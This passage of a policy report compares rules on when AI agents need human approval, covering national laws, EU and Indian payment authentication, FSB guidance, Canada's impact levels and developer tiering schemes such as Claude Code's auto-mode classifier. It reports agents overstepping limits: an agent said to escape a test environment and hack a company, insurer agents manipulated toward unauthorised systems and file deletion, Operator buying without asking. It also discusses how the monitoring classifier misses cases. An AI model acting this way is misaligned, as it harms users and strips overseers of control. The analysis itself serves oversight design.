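| Rejecting the job applicant | Unassigned in the Opinions; by law the applicant can refuse a solely automated decision | Probably high-stakes; approval recommended | Probably high-impact; human supervision, but not necessarily approval | Review on request, not necessarily by a human |
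| Paying the new supplier €400 | Unassigned | Named as irreversible, but a company may set a minimum amount | Not high-impact | Outside Article 20 |
| Permanently deleting old customer records | Unassigned, though hard to reconcile with the user's final say | Named as irreversible; approval recommended | Normally not high-impact | Normally outside Article 20 |
| Emailing an apology that admits fault | Unassigned | Irreversible and may trigger liability; approval recommended | Normally not high-impact | Normally outside Article 20 |

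None of the four countries' general rules clearly requires a human to approve any of these actions before the agent carries it out, although China's and Singapore's financial rules are stricter about some payments. Binding laws cover little besides the rejection. Only Singapore's framework addresses the last three actions reasonably directly, and it is voluntary.

### The state, the company or the user?

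In China, the state reserves the right to decide which uses of agents are acceptable in sensitive sectors. For ordinary office work, it has so far left companies to decide which actions are high-risk, much as Singapore does. Chinese companies, however, make these decisions knowing that a regulator may later measure them against official guidance and that binding rules could replace their choices. *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), a short note from the University of Hong Kong, contrasts China's "top-down" approach with Singapore's "bottom-up" one. That contrast fairly describes how the two governments choose where agents should be used, but it is less accurate about approval.

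OhmyNews also says that South Korea regulates where AI is used, while China regulates what it does. This is partly right, since a list of sectors doesn't specify which actions, such as deletions, an agent must stop before taking. But point 11 of the Chinese Opinions also sorts agents by sector, and point 6, which does concern actions, has no specifics yet. Singapore's list currently comes closer to regulating by action, although it is only advice.

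South Korea's legislature names the sensitive areas, and companies judge whether their systems fall within them and what supervision should involve. Brazil's legislature defines which decisions can be reviewed and lets the company choose whether a human or a machine reviews them.

The company therefore decides most of the categories of actions that need human approval in all four countries. Users have a formal final say in China and may be able to set their own limits in Singapore. The job applicant isn't a user in either system. They can influence the outcome only after the agent has rejected them, through the data protection laws of China, South Korea and Brazil.

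## When do banks, payment systems and platforms demand a human?

European and Indian payment rules use the payment amount to determine when payers must prove their identity, which is not quite the same as approving a payment. Legislators and regulators designed these rules for people paying by phone or card. Newer guidance for financial firms addresses AI agents directly but leaves each firm to choose its own thresholds.

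### Europe's thresholds

Under EU law, a bank must normally apply "strong customer authentication" when a customer makes an electronic payment. The customer has to supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the exemptions. The main ones for online payments are:

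| Exemption | Condition |
|---|---|
| Low value | The payment is at most €30, and since the last authentication the customer has made either no more than €100 of such payments or no more than five of them |
| Low risk | The payment is at most €100, €250 or €500, depending on the bank's fraud rate, and shows no warning signs |
| Recurring | The payee and amount stay the same, and the customer authenticated the first payment |
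| Trusted payee | The payee is on a list that the customer authenticated |
| Corporate process | A business uses a dedicated payment channel that the authorities consider at least as secure |

The low-value exemption spares people from authenticating a €4 purchase. Its running limits protect against a thief who makes many small payments and prevent anyone from splitting €400 into fourteen payments of under €30. An agent that bought ten €20 items in a row would reach the limit whether the bank counted the number of payments or their total value. Britain has kept the same structure with slightly different amounts, £25 and £85, in *Article 16 Low-value transactions* of the rulebook of its financial regulator, the FCA.

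The low-risk exemption depends on the bank's fraud rate across all payments of that type. For bank transfers, the rate must be at or below 0.015% to exempt transfers of up to €100, 0.01% for up to €250 and 0.005% for up to €500. Two customers making identical €400 transfers may face different requirements because their banks have different fraud rates. The bank must also look for signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or a payee in a high-risk location. An agent that pays invoices at 3 a.m. from a data centre might look suspicious even when it is doing what its user asked.

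These exemptions are optional, so a bank can still ask for authentication when the law doesn't require it. The thresholds are likely to stay in force for a while. The European Parliament has tentatively scheduled a vote on replacement payment rules for 14 December 2026, but most of them would not apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

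### Authentication and approval

Authentication protects mainly against payments by someone other than the account holder. It offers little protection when an authorized person makes a bad payment. A finance manager fooled by a fake invoice can still authenticate the transfer.

One part of the European rules, "dynamic linking", does come close to an approval requirement. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code becomes invalid if the agent changes either one. The tool design discussed earlier, which saves an action's details until someone approves it, gives similar protection. Dynamic linking also allows batches, provided the code covers the total and the specified payees. An agent could prepare 30 invoices for a manager to authenticate together.

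The safeguard fails if the company gives the agent the password and access to the device that produces the codes. The bank would then receive a valid code for a payment that no human had seen. The law requires customers to take reasonable steps to protect these credentials, but the bank may be unable to tell who used them.

### India's threshold for recurring payments

India has separate limits for recurring payments by card, prepaid wallet or UPI, its instant payment network. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since 21 April, consolidates its earlier circulars on them. The customer first registers a standing instruction, called an e-mandate, using an extra factor of authentication such as a one-time code. The first payment also needs the extra factor, but the customer can combine the two steps.

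Later payments of up to ₹15,000, roughly $160, can go through without it. The limit is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The central bank doesn't say in the framework why this limit is higher, but these payees are usually regulated firms, and someone who misses an insurance premium can lose their cover. If the amount varies, the customer can set a lower maximum for each payment.

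The customer must also receive a notice at least 24 hours before most payments, naming the merchant, the amount and the time. They can then cancel that payment or the whole mandate. If they do nothing, the payment goes through. IMDA and OpenAI recommend the opposite default for agents, which is to block an action when nobody responds. India's default is easier to defend because the customer has already authenticated both the mandate and its first payment. However, cancelling takes more effort than doing nothing, because the customer must authenticate the cancellation.

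This system works well for an agent that pays the same software supplier every month, but not for one that searches for the cheapest groceries. The grocery agent may not know tomorrow's merchant or price in time to send the notice. It also keeps choosing new merchants, while the framework is designed for merchants the customer has already dealt with once.

### What the Financial Stability Board changed

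The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and issues non-binding guidance. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggested controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. A firm could require one or two people to approve transactions "above a certain value". It could also deny agents direct access to payment systems, so that a human would have to execute every payment.

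The draft didn't specify the value. A single figure would have been hard to justify, since €10,000 is routine for a large company's treasury but could be most of a pensioner's savings. Any fixed amount would also let through smaller payments to a fraudster. The draft partly dealt with this by suggesting human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope people had originally set for the agent. If that scope listed a company's existing suppliers, paying a new one would need approval whatever the amount.

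Some of the draft's examples were not based on amounts. For example, it suggested that a human might approve every AI decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as decisions on health insurance claims.

The FSB published the final version of the guidance on 15 October. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The guidance also describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that the intensity of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

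This changes the emphasis more than the principle, because the June draft already mentioned approval "at appropriate checkpoints". The FSB attributed the stronger wording to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. CNA also mentions a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In finance, DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer, where people could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

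The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This matters for approval limits because employers often give people more authority as they build a good record. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's behaviour can change when it receives new tools or prompts. An agent that has paid 200 invoices correctly may therefore deserve less trust after an update, and a sensible firm would reconsider the agent's approval limit then.

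In its response to the draft, the industry group Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive requirements. That request is reasonable given how much financial firms differ, but it would let two banks follow the same guidance and set very different triggers for human approval.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, took a similar approach in the AI risk guidelines it proposed in November 2025. Financial firms would assess each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and match their controls to the result. The third factor is useful for agents because a bank relies much more on an agent that makes payments than on a model that suggests them to a clerk, even if both use the same software.

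### Recording consent in advance

People often delegate payments because they don't want to approve each one. Agent payment protocols try to make this possible by recording what the user has agreed to in a form that shops and banks can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses records called "mandates", which the user signs cryptographically so that others can detect any later change.

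Suppose that on Monday an employee asks an agent to buy a refundable office chair for at most €250, from either of two named shops, by Friday. The purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into an "intent mandate" containing the price limit, the shops, the refund condition and the expiry date. The employee checks and signs it.
2. On Wednesday one of the shops cuts the price of a suitable chair to €230. The shop's system signs a "cart" stating the exact chair, price and terms.
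3. The agent checks the cart against the intent mandate and finds that it meets every condition.
4. The agent sends the payment request, along with a record telling the card network and the bank that an agent is involved and that the employee was not present.

If the chair cost €260, the agent would have no authority to buy it. The employee could instead have required the agent to come back with the finished cart, and then signed the exact purchase on Wednesday. The protocol supports both arrangements and doesn't determine which one a purchase needs. The shop or the bank can also require the employee to come back and confirm, even if the employee had chosen to let the agent buy without confirmation.

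The employee's signature on Monday is good evidence of consent, but it may not satisfy the European authentication rules. Dynamic linking requires a specific payee and amount, but on Monday the employee knew only two possible shops and a maximum price. The bank would have to authenticate the employee again on Wednesday or use an exemption. The €230 payment for the chair could qualify as low-risk if the bank's card fraud rate were no higher than 0.06%, the limit for card payments of up to €250.

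India has planned a system that relies more on advance consent. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, September 2026), citing Reuters, describes a proposed protocol that would let agents make small payments without separate approval for each one. The protocol would build on a tool for delegating payment authority and another that reserves money for several future payments. Banks were limiting these reservations to about $105 for up to 90 days, though the limits could change for agents. Mondaq's *FinTales March 2026* (2026), which describes earlier pilots, gives the example of an instruction to pay an electricity bill if it is below ₹3,000.

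Reserving money limits losses more reliably than instructing the agent does. Seth (2026), in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, imagines a user who reserves about ₹10,000 and tells an agent to keep weekly grocery spending below ₹2,000. If the agent misunderstood and tried to spend ten times that amount, it could take only the money reserved. If it followed the instruction, the money could run out after about five weeks. The user would then have to authorise another reservation, which gives them a regular occasion to check what the agent has been buying.

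On 11 September, Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that the network's operator had paused the plan to work on user protection, liability and governance.

### Does agreeing to a limit approve each payment?

The law often allows a payer to consent to a series of payments, as in EU payment law and India's e-mandates. Authentication rules then determine how often the payer must prove that the consent is theirs.

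A spending limit replaces only part of what a person would do when approving a payment. In setting one, the user decides how much money to put at risk but does not check whether the seller is honest, the invoice is correct or the product is the right one. Seth gives the example of an agent that buys a cheaper product than the one the household normally uses. The bank has no reason to refuse the purchase because it is within the limit, so the user ends up with the wrong product.

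That result is tolerable for groceries, where approving each purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Prior consent is weakest when the payee is new, because the user could not have considered that payee when setting the limit. The European rules on trusted payees and India's rule on first payments both treat a new payee as a reason to involve the payer again. A signed mandate has much the same effect if it names the permitted shops, but not if it only sets a spending limit, such as €500.

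### When the other side refuses

Even clear consent from the user may not be enough, because an agent also needs the cooperation of the banks and platforms it deals with. In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps to compare prices or place orders, but it was meant to hand control back to the owner for sensitive steps such as payment.

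Within days, the messaging and payment app WeChat had logged some owners out. Others reported warnings or blocked access in shopping, payment and banking apps. People at WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls might have responded to the assistant. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, then restricted its use in banking and payment apps.

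The owners had authorised the agent, and ByteDance had built in a pause before payment, but the apps were stricter and required a human to do all the tapping. They had a good security reason, since malware can also read a screen and imitate taps, and a bank can't easily tell it apart from an assistant the owner has chosen. Some also had a commercial reason. A shopping platform earns money when people look at its advertisements, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product ignores them. An outsider can't easily tell how much each reason counted. eBay's ban on unapproved ordering agents raises the same question.

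Better identification would remove part of the security problem. In August 2026 China's payment industry association adopted a convention with a "know your agent" rule, named after "know your customer", the duty of banks to check who their customers are. For an agent, the equivalent would be to check which software is making a request, who is responsible for it and what its user has allowed. A bank that knew this could accept Doubao and still block malware. It could also still refuse Doubao, and the user would then have to turn to a competition authority or switch banks.

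### The €400 payment

Suppose the example company banks in the EU and its agent tries to send €400 to the new supplier by bank transfer. The amount is far above the €30 limit. The supplier is not on the company's list of trusted payees, and adding it would require authentication. Setting up a recurring payment wouldn't avoid authentication either, because the first payment requires it.

The bank could apply the low-risk exemption only if its fraud rate on transfers were at most 0.005%, or €5 in every €100,000, and its checks found nothing unusual about the payment. If its fraud rate were 0.008%, the exemption would only cover transfers up to €250, so someone would have to authenticate the €400 transfer. They would see the supplier's name and the amount before agreeing.

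Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to offer to check the payee's name on euro transfers, according to The Paypers. The check could reveal that the account belongs to someone other than the supplier on the invoice. It wouldn't help if a fraudster had opened an account in the name of a real but worthless company, and a warning is useful only if the agent passes it on or has instructions to stop.

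In India, the first payment in a recurring series would need the extra factor, and so would every later payment of the same size, because €400 is well above ₹15,000. The FSB's guidance wouldn't apply to the example company, which isn't a financial institution, but the guidance could influence an agent that the company's bank provides.

Many businesses, however, pay invoices through the dedicated corporate channels that the European rules exempt, so the bank may not ask anyone to authenticate the €400 payment. The company's own approval rules then determine whether a human looks at the new supplier.

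## How do developers and organisations sort actions into approval tiers?

A company can't write a separate rule for everything its agent might do, so it usually groups actions into approval tiers, such as act freely, ask first and never act. The hard part is deciding which actions belong in each tier.

### Building a tier table

The company should first list every action its agent can take with its tools, which will include more than the tasks anyone has in mind for it. The Chinese practitioner's guide on Mondaq recommends tracing the whole chain: who starts the agent, what data it reads, which tools it calls, whether the result takes effect automatically and whether anyone can undo it. One tool may need several entries. The example agent uses the same email tool to send delivery notices and to admit fault.

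Next, the company rates each action from 0 to 3 on five factors and adds up the scores, as shown in the table below. Published schemes use similar factors, but these numbers are only an illustration. "People affected" is 0 if the loss would fall on the company alone, and 3 if it would fall on someone who had no say in the use of the agent.

| Action | Size of harm | Hard to undo | People affected | Sensitive data | Unusual | Total |
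|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently deleting old customer records | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Rejecting the job applicant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Emailing an apology that admits fault | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Paying the new supplier €400 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Several of these scores are debatable. The deletion gets 3 for harm because one command could remove thousands of records, but only 1 for people affected because few former customers will ever need theirs. The rejection gets 0 for "unusual" because the agent rejects applicants every day.

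The company then sets cut-offs. Suppose the agent may act freely on a total of 0 to 3, needs one approver for 4 to 7, and needs two for 8 or more. Reading an invoice or sending a delivery notice would score about 1, so the agent wouldn't need approval. To test the cut-offs, the company can use the table to score the actions in last month's log and count the approval requests they would have triggered. If the finance manager would have received 90 requests a day, the company needs a higher cut-off or more approvers.

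Finally, the company names the approvers and decides what the agent does if none of them responds.

| Action | Tier | Who approves | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the records | Two approvers | Database owner and data protection lead | The records stay, and the agent sends a reminder if a legal deadline for deletion is near |
| Rejecting the applicant | Two approvers | Recruiter and hiring manager | The application stays open and goes to another recruiter after three days |
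| Sending the apology | One approver | Company lawyer | After a day, the agent sends a reply that admits nothing |
| Paying the supplier | One approver | Finance manager | The invoice stays unpaid and goes to a deputy before it is due |

In every row, the action is blocked if nobody answers the approval request, as IMDA and OpenAI recommend. But blocking the action isn't enough, because a company that leaves an application waiting forever has in effect rejected the applicant.

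The "never act" tier works better as a list than as a score. Lavi's proof applies here too, since low scores on four factors can offset a very high one on the fifth. The guide on Mondaq lists actions such as deleting audit logs, bypassing security policies and raising the agent's own permissions. It advises companies to make the software block these actions even with someone's approval.

### Changing one weight

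All five factors have had equal weight so far. If the company gives "people affected" a weight of zero, because its managers think the table should protect the company's own interests, the rejection falls from 9 to 6 and needs only the recruiter's approval. The deletion falls to 9 and the apology to 6, while the payment stays at 6, so all three keep their tiers. Only the job applicant, who had no part in choosing the weights, loses protection.

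Doubling the weight on "hard to undo" instead would put all four actions in the top tier, because even the payment would reach 8. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any of these tables over the others. But the company had to write down its weights, so an auditor or a works council can see the zero and object to it. They could not do that if an experienced manager had sorted the actions by intuition.

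### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal departments must score any system that makes or helps make an administrative decision about a client. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A system is at Level I if it scores up to 25% of the maximum for risk, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

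Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points and a human must make the final decision. The department's deputy head must approve a Level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must do so for a Level IV system.

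Canada amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at the upper two levels. It also proposed that people review the system's output at those levels for accuracy and appropriateness. Under the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance, human involvement still increases with the level.

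If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it can deduct 15% from a system's risk score, which can move the system to a lower level. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. After the deduction it has 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, and no human has to make the final decision. That is reasonable if the mitigation makes wrong decisions rarer or easier to correct, but some of the points are for consultation and privacy measures, which may do neither.

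Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for all impacts on rights, health, economic interests and the environment, while the type of decision carries only 8. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and type of decision, but zero elsewhere, would get 36% and land in Level II. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly pick up more points under other headings, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. IMDA, by contrast, advises denying unfamiliar actions by default.

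The Directive is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR on one point. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the Directive covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the Directive may cover an AI agent that delegates or transacts. It adds that the 2023 amendments extended the Directive to departments' internal services, so a federal department's recruitment agent could also be covered. But the level would apply to the whole system, not to each action the agent takes.

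### Coding agents sort by type of action

Tencent's CodeBuddy sorts actions by type, without scoring them. According to IMDA, the agent can by default read files without approval, but needs approval to edit them, run a command or make a network request. Calls to outside tools follow separate "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules.

Tencent also varies how long an approval lasts. Permission to edit expires with the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project or for that command. This looks backwards, since a command can wipe a disk and an edit is usually easy to reverse. Tencent partly compensates by checking commands the user has already allowed. For example, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a permitted download command later includes an instruction to write an unexpected file. Users and organisations can also loosen the defaults for a prototype or tighten them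 for a project with access to live systems.

Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files, and users came to approve almost everything. Its newer auto mode hands most of these approvals to a classifier, a second model that judges proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out three tiers:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead, as do narrow types of action that the user has allowed.
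- Edits inside the project folder go ahead, because developers can review them through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to ignore a rule. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a human, or ends the process if no one is available.

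Anthropic also had to choose a cut-off. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In these samples, that means about 810 fewer wrong blocks and about five more missed cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The example company could face the same problem if a manager told its agent to "tidy up the customer database", an instruction that may or may not cover permanent deletion.

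In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a different set of tiers for Operator, the OpenAI agent that bought the eggs. Operator was supposed to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline high-risk tasks. Buying the eggs belonged in the first tier, but Operator did not ask, so even a well-designed tier doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop.

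### Matching the approver to the risk

The guide on Mondaq divides actions into eight classes and matches the approver to the type of risk, instead of sending every request to the employee's manager. Under this scheme, the example agent's four actions would need at least seven approvals: two each for the payment, the deletion and the rejection, and one for the apology. A large company can arrange that, but in a firm of five, the same person might give most of the approvals.

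The guide also makes each approval valid for one action only. If the details change, the agent must ask again, and no one may put a high-risk action on a permanent "allow" list. These rules would prohibit CodeBuddy's lasting permissions for dangerous commands.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, requires one human approval for each monthly run of its payroll agent. Before the run, the human resources director authorises the records the agent may use and a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The approval covers many salaries but lapses after a month.

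### Rules written for the model

Developers also give their models written guidance for situations that no tier covers. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when a model works alone. Anthropic writes that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Because waiting can waste a lot of time, it also suggests that Claude keep working where it can and make its choices easy to reverse.

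OpenAI revises its Model Spec, the equivalent document, fairly often. Editions from 2025 told models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, for example by backing up a folder before running a script that changes it. They also told models to confirm significant side effects that the user might not expect or, if no one could be reached, to prefer a safe default, such as stopping with an error message.

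Both documents support a pause before the example agent deletes the customer records, though a backup would make the pause less important. They cover the job rejection less well, because it destroys no data and is exactly what the user asked for. A model could follow this guidance and send the rejection without pausing. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harm to third parties, but that isn't a rule about when to seek approval.

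Less is known about the limits AI companies set for agents in their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which consequential decisions these companies reserve for humans, and proposes that they disclose any case in which an agent made a reserved decision.

### Who can loosen whose rule

Anthropic and OpenAI both rank their own firmest rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. A business can restrict what its users may change, and users can adjust the rest. Anthropic also asks Claude to examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

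Claude Code's settings follow this order only in part:

| Who | Ways to tighten | Ways to loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Write the default block rules | Change the default mode |
| An organisation's administrators | Add blocks that apply whatever users request; turn auto mode off | List trusted systems; make auto mode the default |
| The user | Choose manual approval | Allow narrow types of command; switch to a mode with fewer checks |

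While auto mode is on, it suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise, the classifier would never check the riskiest actions. The classifier should also never approve sending a company's secrets outside the company, but Anthropic notes that users can switch modes or run the command themselves. By contrast, no customer setting lifts the ban on purchases in Claude in Chrome.

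An approval rule can become looser when one agent delegates to another, even if nobody changes a setting. When an agent passes part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so the whole task appears authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier before the handoff, while it can still compare the task with the user's original request, and again when the results come back.

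### Can an agent earn a looser tier?

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies should relax approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable. Developers would use performance data to judge when an agent is reliable enough, and deployers would match oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. An approval rule that made sense for a new agent may only waste time after a year without errors. The case for relaxing requirements this way is strong when agents take far more actions than people can check.

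However, a record consists mostly of routine actions. Suppose the example agent has made 200 payments without a mistake. If the payments were independent and alike, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.5%. But if only four of them went to new suppliers, the same calculation for new suppliers gives an upper limit of about 53%. Lowering that limit to 2% would take 149 such payments in a row without an error, or more than six years at two new suppliers a month.

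Anthropic's tests have the same imbalance. They used 10,000 routine actions but only 52 real cases of overstepping, so the true miss rate, measured at 17%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Developers can also invent rare cases, and the classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. But these attempts are a different kind of action from the 52 real cases, so the lower miss rate may not hold for real actions.

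An agent can also change after it has built its track record. The Financial Stability Board warned about new tools and prompts, and Bengio and colleagues cite research from Shanghai AI Lab in which particular experiences stored in an agent's memory weakened its safety training.

A company can meet much of this objection by keeping a separate record for each class of action. Rare actions cost little to keep in a strict tier because they produce few requests. At €3 per request, the company would save €588 by no longer asking about the 196 payments to known suppliers, and would spend €12 to keep asking about the four payments to new ones.

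Job rejections are harder to sort because they are both frequent and serious. The agent could soon have a long record of rejections, but the company would struggle to tell whether they were right. An unpaid supplier will complain, but employers rarely find out that an applicant they rejected would have done the job well.

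## Do cultures differ in what should be left to a human?

Any table of approval tiers reflects somebody's view of which losses matter, and that view may vary between countries. No published study appears to compare countries on which agent actions should need human approval. The closest comparison is of how much people in different countries want to control AI in general.

### Wanting control over AI

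*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one of six imagined future systems, such as an AI that manages a home or one that analyses team meetings. They rated how important it is for people to control what the system does and to feel connected to it. They also chose the description closer to their ideal AI in each of nine pairs, two of which appear in the last rows of the table.

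| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with autonomy to AI with little autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer spontaneous AI to AI that mainly does tasks humans have planned | 25% | 31% | 63% |

The groups differed modestly in their ratings of control. Group membership explained about 5% of the variation in those ratings (η² = .05), compared with 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices combined. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen European American would rate control higher than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. All three groups rated control well above the scale's midpoint.

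The gap on autonomy is much wider, and autonomy is more relevant to when an agent must stop. But an AI can have autonomy and still ask before it deletes a database, and a person who values control may be satisfied with a stop button. Neither answer shows whether someone would let the example agent pay a new supplier €400 without asking.

Ge and colleagues explain the pattern by how people see themselves. They describe an independent model of the self, common among European Americans, in which a person acts on an environment that stays in the background. In an interdependent model, more common in China, people adjust to their surroundings, so an active AI is less of an intrusion. A pilot study of 373 people supported the proposed cultural difference, since Chinese participants were more likely to want the environment to influence the person. However, the pilot and the main survey used separate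 samples, so they can't show that the same people who hold the interdependent view want less control over AI.

The Chinese participants were also younger, more often male and less familiar with AI. Adjusting for these differences and for income still left a gap on control of 0.44 points between European Americans and Chinese, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.71.

### Surveys about agents

Survey respondents mostly want agents to ask before acting, wherever they live. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on more than a thousand participants from several world regions. About eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, even if asking made the systems slower.

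In Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, 77% of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan preferred human approval before an agent acts, and 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction themselves. Sumsub, which commissioned the survey, sells identity checks and so benefits if consumers appear cautious. The questions also differed from those of the Collective Intelligence Project, so the small gap between 77% and 80% is weak evidence of a real difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese users would happily let agents act alone. Perhaps people who like the idea of autonomous AI become more careful when asked about their own bank account.

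In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed AI agents in small groups. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. The lab's summary reports this result for both countries together, so it suggests that Americans and Indians can agree on the value of an approval step, but it doesn't show whether they would require one for the same actions.

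### Which roles people would hand over

Larger surveys have asked about whole jobs instead of single actions. *Who lets AI take over* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2023 survey responses from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. On average, 76% would use an AI companion for day-to-day support and 61% would discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot. Only 50% would let an AI teach their child, and 45% would accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor.

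Willingness to accept the AI doctor ranged from 26% to 71% across countries. Even after adjustment for gender, trust in online information, optimism and other personal traits, the most and least willing countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points. Egypt was near the top and France near the bottom.

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* proposes a reason why cultures differ in what they would leave to a human. The researchers asked 500 people in each of 20 countries which traits a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist needs, and how far AI could ever have those traits. People feared AI more in a job when they saw a larger gap between what the job needs and what AI could offer. People in two countries could therefore have the same opinion of AI and still disagree about leaving recruitment to it, if those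 in one country expect a manager to be warm and those in the other expect only competence.

The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* adds that people feared AI journalists least, probably because readers can decide what to do with an article, whereas a defendant has little choice about a judge's decision. By that reasoning, a rejected job applicant is more like the defendant, because the applicant also has little choice about the outcome.

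The two surveys rank countries differently. A news summary of *Fears About Artificial Intelligence*, by Dong and colleagues, lists India and Saudi Arabia among the more fearful countries, especially about AI judges and doctors. Yankouskaya and colleagues place both countries among the more willing to delegate. The surveys covered different roles, which may explain part of the difference, but people can also fear a technology and still intend to use it. A developer who wanted to set stricter defaults for "cautious" countries would have to choose which survey to rely on.

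### General attitudes to AI

The broadest surveys are even less informative about approval. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. It also found that the two feelings were nearly equal worldwide and often occurred in the same people. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that, on average, 56% of people under 35 were excited and 52% were nervous, so at least 8% were both. A nervous person might want to approve every step an agent takes, or might not use one at all.

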